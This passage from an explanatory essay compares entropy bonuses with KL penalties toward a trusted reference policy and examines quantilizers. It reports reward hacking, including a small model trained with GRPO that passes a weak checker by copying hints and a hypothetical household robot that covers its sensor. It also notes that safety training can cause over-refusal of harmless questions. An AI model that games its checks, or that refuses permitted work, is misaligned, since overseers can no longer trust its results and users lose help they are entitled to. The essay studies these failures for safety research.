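| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |

Training with random rewards changed almost nothing, so the fall in the third row comes from the entropy rather than from further training. The models trained toward high entropy also got worse at math and programming.

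The formula suggests why. An agent with an entropy bonus of weight c and a KL penalty of weight b toward a reference ρ, and no other reward, maximizes

$$c\,H(\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = (b+c)\,H(\pi) + b\sum_a \pi(a)\log\rho(a)$$

and the solution is

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \rho(a)^{\,b/(b+c)}$$

The entropy term flattens the reference policy, making common actions less common and rare ones, including rare harmful ones, more common. When the two terms have equal weight, each reference probability becomes its square root, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The household robot would then cover its sensor 5.8% of the time instead of 1%, even if doing so earned no reward.

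This doesn't show that entropy is harmful in general. These models had learned to refuse in a few stock phrases, which is why their refusals have low entropy. In a model that readily complied with harmful requests, compliance might have low entropy instead, and training toward low entropy could then reinforce it. The experiment also used entropy as the only reward. Engineers normally add a small entropy bonus to a task reward, which would have a weaker effect that the experiment didn't measure.

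### When the base is not the safe policy

Shen and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty in their low-entropy training. At a weight of 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of jailbreaks but lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and 3.7 on a programming test. At 0.001 it resisted 99.1%, and at 0.005 it resisted 98.3% and had its best scores on both ability tests. The strongest anchor, a weight of 0.01, left the model least safe, resisting only 93.6% of jailbreaks.

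The original models, which served as the reference, failed against roughly one jailbreak in six, so a penalty for departing from them is partly a penalty for refusing more often. This would explain why the anchor appears to do the reverse of what it is for. The size of the effect depends on how far the base has to move. If the base complies with 16% of harmful requests, cutting that to 1% takes a divergence of at least 0.13 nats. If it complies with 99%, getting down to 1% takes at least 4.5 nats. An anchor therefore hinders safety training much more when the base model is unsafe and needs the most change than when it is already mostly safe.

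Shen and colleagues interpret the loss of ability at the weakest setting as overfitting to patterns of refusal. They also report that longer training made models occasionally refuse harmless questions. A score that counts resisted jailbreaks can't detect this, since a model that refused everything would get 100%. Some of the extra safety measured at low weights may therefore be excessive refusal. The reward was faulty because confidence is only a proxy for safety, and the anchor again limited how far training exploited that flaw.

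Moya and colleagues put the dependence on the reference into an inequality. If K is the KL divergence of the trained policy from its reference, then the probabilities of hacking under the two policies satisfy

$$\big|\,p_{\text{hack}}(\pi) - p_{\text{hack}}(\rho)\,\big| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

This bound limits decreases in hacking as much as increases. A policy within 0.02 nats of its reference has a hacking rate within ten percentage points of the reference's. So the bound implies little hacking only if the reference rarely hacks and K is small. The penalty weight alone doesn't ensure that K is small. Moya and colleagues show that K can't exceed 1 divided by the penalty weight when rewards are between 0 and 1 and training starts at the reference. A weight of 0.01 therefore permits a K of up to 100 nats, but the bound on hacking rules nothing out once K reaches 2 nats.

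### Why some developers dropped the penalty

According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work on reasoning models has generally removed the KL penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, because developers want the model to move further from where it started. They cite the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. However, the developers of Kimi, another family of models, kept the penalty because it made training more stable.

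The math results above are consistent with dropping the anchoring penalty, which lowered accuracy or left it about the same when a fixed rule checked the answers. A developer who trusts the checker has little reason to use a penalty to guard against its errors. Even without the penalty, algorithms such as GRPO typically clip each update to keep it small, but this only slows the policy's change.

A fixed rule can accept wrong answers. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

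An anchor would have helped here, but only up to a point. The model began from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% failed the check. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting policy matched its examples, the two would stay equally common at every penalty weight. At most half of the answers would then be correct, which is still far better than 2.2%. By the same reasoning, if the reference policy produced one hack for every thousand correct answers, hacks would stay at about a thousandth of the answers the checker accepts.

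To get past the limit set by the reference, Moya and colleagues added information that neither the reference nor the checker had. They audited accepted answers against correct labels and adjusted each training step to make the hacks they found less likely. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the answers to new prompts were correct, and when they audited a quarter of them, 95.2% were. Correct labels are easy to get for digit sequences but expensive for most of the work people want from language models.

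### Swapping only the reference

None of these studies replaces a trusted reference with a uniform one in a task with a faulty reward while keeping everything else the same. They change the weight of one penalty, move the reference, or reward entropy by itself. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher experiment, which varied the size of the KL budget, and the corridor and walking experiments on entropy rewards don't make this comparison either. The claim that the trusted reference is what protects against a faulty reward therefore rests on the formula and indirect evidence.

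The missing experiment would be cheap in a small world. The box-pushing grid would serve, since it has few actions and a known exploit, and experimenters can compute its true reward exactly. Every agent would use the same algorithm and the same faulty reward, and the penalty would enter the value estimates in the same way for all of them. Episodes would have a fixed length, so that the constant separating entropy from a KL penalty could not affect when they end. Only the reference would differ:

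- the uniform policy;
- the recorded behavior of people, or of an agent trained without the exploit, whose rate of using it the experimenters have measured;
- the same probabilities assigned to the wrong actions.

A trusted policy is less random than the uniform one and also contains information about which actions are acceptable. The scrambled reference helps separate these two differences because it has the trusted policy's entropy but none of that information. For the household robot at b = 1, swapping the operators' probabilities for vacuuming and covering the sensor would raise the rate of covering it from 3.6% to 93%, compared with 64% under the uniform reference.

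Experimenters should sweep the penalty weight separately for each reference, because the same weight can constrain the agent more with one reference than with another. They can then plot how often the agent uses the exploit against how much real work it does. If agents with the trusted reference hack less at every level of real work, and the scrambled reference does no better than the uniform one, then knowledge in the trusted reference explains the protection. If the curves for the trusted and uniform references coincide, then most of the benefit comes from limiting optimization, and an entropy bonus would work as well.

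A second round could mix the exploit into the trusted reference at 0.1%, 1% and 10% to measure how quickly the advantage disappears. Testing a language model would need a different design, because choosing uniformly among tokens produces gibberish. Experimenters could instead have the model choose from a fixed list of complete answers, some of them exploits. They could then repeat the test with each exploit listed in ten different wordings, to see whether duplicates matter as much in practice as they did for the hundred plans.

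## How the two goals come to be confused

Much of the confusion between entropy bonuses and KL penalties starts with statements that are true but easy to misread. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a correct lemma titled "Equivalence of KL Penalty and Entropy Bonus". A reader who took that title to mean the two are interchangeable would be surprised by *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), in which an entropy term failed to prevent reward hacking in language models, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable.

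### One formula under several names

The lemma states the identity from the first section, in which a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term that depends on the reference policy. The word "equivalence" is misleading unless the reference policy is uniform, in which case that term is constant.

Other works use the same name for both penalties. Schulman and colleagues call the reward minus a KL penalty the "entropy-augmented" return, whatever the reference policy is. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) calls such a penalty an "entropy bonus". A survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has a section headed "KL control (maximum entropy RL)", although its text uses "maximum entropy RL" only when the prior is uniform. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) is clearer, presenting KL-regularized learning as a generalization of entropy-regularized learning. An entropy bonus is one kind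 of KL penalty, but it doesn't have the benefits of a penalty toward a trusted policy.

The word "anchor" causes similar confusion. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty anchors a language model to the model it started as, so that it doesn't forget what it has learned. Hussing and colleagues instead anchor separate training runs to the uniform policy. They prove that the KL divergence between two runs' policies stays below a chosen limit if the temperature is high enough relative to the disagreement between the runs' value estimates. But two household robots with the same faulty sensor and b = 1 would both cover it 64% of the time, with zero divergence between their policies.

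Some researchers use the same algebra to separate the two goals. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls the choice of a uniform reference "less obvious" than the reasons for using entropy, especially when there are many possible actions. *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) points out that ordinary entropy can't express a preference for one action over another. It proposes a reference that gives a preferred action probability 1 − ε and divides ε among the rest. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01b points for the preferred action and 6.8b for each of the others.

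### "Random" without a distribution

Popular summaries of quantilizers often leave out the base distribution. A forum post for beginners, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes the method as ranking a set of possible actions and picking randomly from the top fraction. Its conclusion attributes the safety of quantilizers to "randomly choosing from a selection of the top options". The post does suggest training a program to propose what people would do, but only as a way to get the list of actions. A reader who remembers only the conclusion will think the randomness provides the safety.

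One commenter asks why randomness would make extreme actions rare, and why the agent shouldn't always take the option at the 95th percentile. Suppose people choose equally often among 1,000 plans, one of which is secretly disastrous. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks each of the top 100 plans 1% of the time, so it picks the disastrous one at most 1% of the time. An agent that always picks the 50th-best plan causes a disaster every time if that plan is the disastrous one. Randomizing limits the risk only because people rarely choose the disastrous plan.

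The word "random" makes the base distribution easy to forget. In another online discussion, somebody imagines a powerful AI that chooses a constitution for the whole world at random from all the 10,000-word texts that could serve as one, and asks how optimistic its future citizens should feel. One commenter objects to using "randomly" to mean "uniformly at random", because it draws attention away from how the AI samples the constitution. Another adds that what is true of most outcomes is likely only if all outcomes are equally probable. The choice would also be random if the AI drew from the constitutions of stable democracies, but people could then feel much more optimistic.

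The description "randomly from the top 10%" is incomplete unless it specifies which distribution the 10% comes from. A quantilizer with a human base policy picks randomly from the best tenth of what people would do.

### A uniform policy as a stand-in

Researchers sometimes call for a trusted policy and then accept a uniform one. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb (2025) proposed an AI Safety Camp project to approximate quantilizers with deep reinforcement learning. The agent would sample *trajectories* (whole sequences of actions and results) from a reference policy and keep only those whose total reward reaches a threshold. Kolb says that researchers typically assume most of the reference policy's trajectories are harmless and that reward measures their desirability well. Kolb then suggests a base model as the reference for language models and "simple policies such as uniform distributions"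 for other applications.

A uniform policy may not satisfy that assumption. A household robot that acts uniformly at random for ten minutes has a 94% chance of covering its sensor at least once, compared with 10% under the operators' policy. Even when most of the reference's behavior is harmless, selecting for reward can make harmful behavior a larger share of what remains. In a single minute, the uniform policy covers the sensor 25% of the time. If the robot keeps only actions that earn at least 2 points, that rises to 50%, compared with 1.6% when the operators' policy is the reference.

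The substitution is still reasonable for the experiments Kolb has in mind. One option is to plant reward hacks in small environments, where a uniform policy is easy to write and may rarely complete a hack that takes many precise moves. These tests could show whether the algorithm approximates a quantilizer correctly. But if the agent hacked its reward anyway, the uniform reference might be the cause, so the result wouldn't be evidence against quantilizers with a trusted base.

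### When one reference does both jobs

The two goals are especially hard to tell apart in language models. A pretrained model writes varied text, and people find most of it acceptable. A KL penalty toward that model therefore both preserves variety and limits drift, even if a developer wants only one of these effects.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses the KL penalty to keep a model exploring. Without it, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 training steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. The developers therefore started with a small penalty, reduced it at step 40 and removed it at step 80. This schedule makes sense for exploration, but a developer who relied on the reference policy to limit harm would have to keep the penalty.

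An entropy bonus can be hard to tune, though it might seem the more natural tool for controlling entropy. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the company Mistral, describes a test in which entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on math problems, but rose too much with the same bonus when it trained on math and code. The report mentions a KL penalty as another way to control entropy.

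People who discuss the KL penalty online also disagree about its purpose. One commenter values it mostly for keeping the model exploring and for slowing its changes enough that the reward model can keep up. Another thinks it is very important that the trained policy be the original policy conditioned on some evidence. The same penalty can serve both purposes, so the disagreement may never show up in the code. The disagreement matters when someone proposes resetting the reference policy during training, which can serve the first commenter's aims but gives up the second's.

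*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the penalty preserves variety. In the exact solution, answers that earn the same reward keep their relative odds from the reference policy. But if the reference makes two answers equally likely and one earns 0.1 more, a common weight of b = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus has the same problem. A policy can collapse while every action keeps a nonzero probability, such as 10⁻⁴³, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it can't.

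GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model to answer either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually the 1 that the original model already favored. The exact solution would have kept the original odds, so training probably narrowed the policy further. One possible explanation, from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, is that ordinary training reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a small lead keeps growing.

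GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy preserves variety but weakens the anchor. It adjusts the rewards of all answers above a chosen threshold so that they become equally likely, however rare they were under the reference. With a threshold of 2 points and b = 1, the household robot would cover its sensor 45% of the time, compared with 3.6% under an ordinary KL penalty. The remedy removes the operators' influence among high-scoring actions, where reward hacks are likely to be.

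GX-Chen and colleagues' method suits tasks where the reward is reliable, and they don't present it as protection against a faulty one. In a test on open-ended questions, it also scored higher than two standard algorithms on a second reward model not used in training, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

A trusted reference can also have little randomness. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a reference whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the experimenters reduced the reference's randomness, the KL penalty grew very large and training became unstable. If the agent and the reference both draw actions from bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, shifting the agent's average action 0.1 away from the reference's produces a divergence of 0.5 nats.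 With a standard deviation of 0.001, the same shift produces 5,000 nats.

Some developers use a separate reward term for each goal. *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024) describes a system that explains its recommendations to users. The system's reward includes a KL penalty toward the pretrained model to guard against reward hacking and an entropy reward for diversity and exploration. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish a uniform reference, which encourages exploration, from a pretrained one, which preserves existing behavior.

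### The opposite mistake

Forgetting the base distribution can also make quantilizers look worse than they are. A forum post argues that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximizer that can use only about log₂(1/q) bits to specify its strategy. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure too, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and wasn't satisfied with the idea.

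If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q that small scores at least as well as a maximizer limited to n bits. Conversely, a maximizer can identify a strategy by its position in a list of randomly drawn strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of them falls in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so the maximizer needs only slightly more than n bits to specify one.

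This compares the two agents' scores, not the harm they do, and assumes a base that covers all strategies. Suppose a disastrous plan takes ten bits to describe, but people would carry it out only once in a million tries. A maximizer limited to ten bits could choose it every time, and so could a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 and a base that favors short descriptions. If the base were people's behavior instead, the same quantilizer would choose the plan at most about 0.1% of the time.

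A maximizer could still use ten bits to pick the best of about a thousand samples of human behavior, which would make it similar to a quantilizer with a human base. But it could then choose only from things people had done, which is a much stricter limit than a cap on the length of its message.

### Questions to ask about a proposal

A reader can often tell which goal a proposal serves by asking whether anyone would deploy the agent that an infinite penalty would produce. That agent would copy its reference policy. The household robot would behave as it did under its operators, which its owner already accepts. With a uniform reference, it would cover its sensor a quarter of the time. The agents in the runs that Hussing and colleagues describe would all act uniformly at random, which nobody would want from a finished agent. This shows that their anchor isn't a safety measure, but it isn't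 an objection to their method, which lowers the temperature as training converges.

For a quantilizer, the same question is what happens when it takes a single sample from its base. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a language model asked how a good person would do a task might imitate somebody who only thinks they are good. Even a base that anyone would deploy can become dangerous once selection begins, so it also matters how much more likely the penalty lets rare harms become.

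It also helps to ask whether relabelling the actions changes the answer. A parent commenting on *explained simply quantilizers* gives their children points for trying new foods, and often argues with them about which trivial changes make an old food count as new. The parent asks whether a superintelligence could likewise generate thousands of variations on one dangerous action. That would work with a uniform base, as it did when the hundred-plan list repeated the exploit. Another commenter replies that a quantilizer samples from a learned approximation of what people, or some other trusted source, would do. If that approximation is accurate, adding variations makes no difference.

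Finally, it matters who vetted the reference policy and in which situations, and often nobody has vetted it at all. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) notes that the reference is often the agent's own policy from the previous round of training. Such a reference drifts along with the agent. There is more reason to trust a pretrained language model, but people who have checked its answers to questions haven't necessarily checked how it behaves when it runs a business for a month.

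The vetting also has to cover a long enough period. Another commenter on the beginners' post warns that a quantilizer's guarantee can weaken when the agent makes a separate choice each day, as in stock trading. With q = 0.1, the agent can be ten times as likely as the base policy to make a given choice each day, so it can be 100,000 times as likely to make a particular series of five choices. If human traders make some ruinous series of choices in one week out of ten million, the agent could make it in one week out of a hundred.
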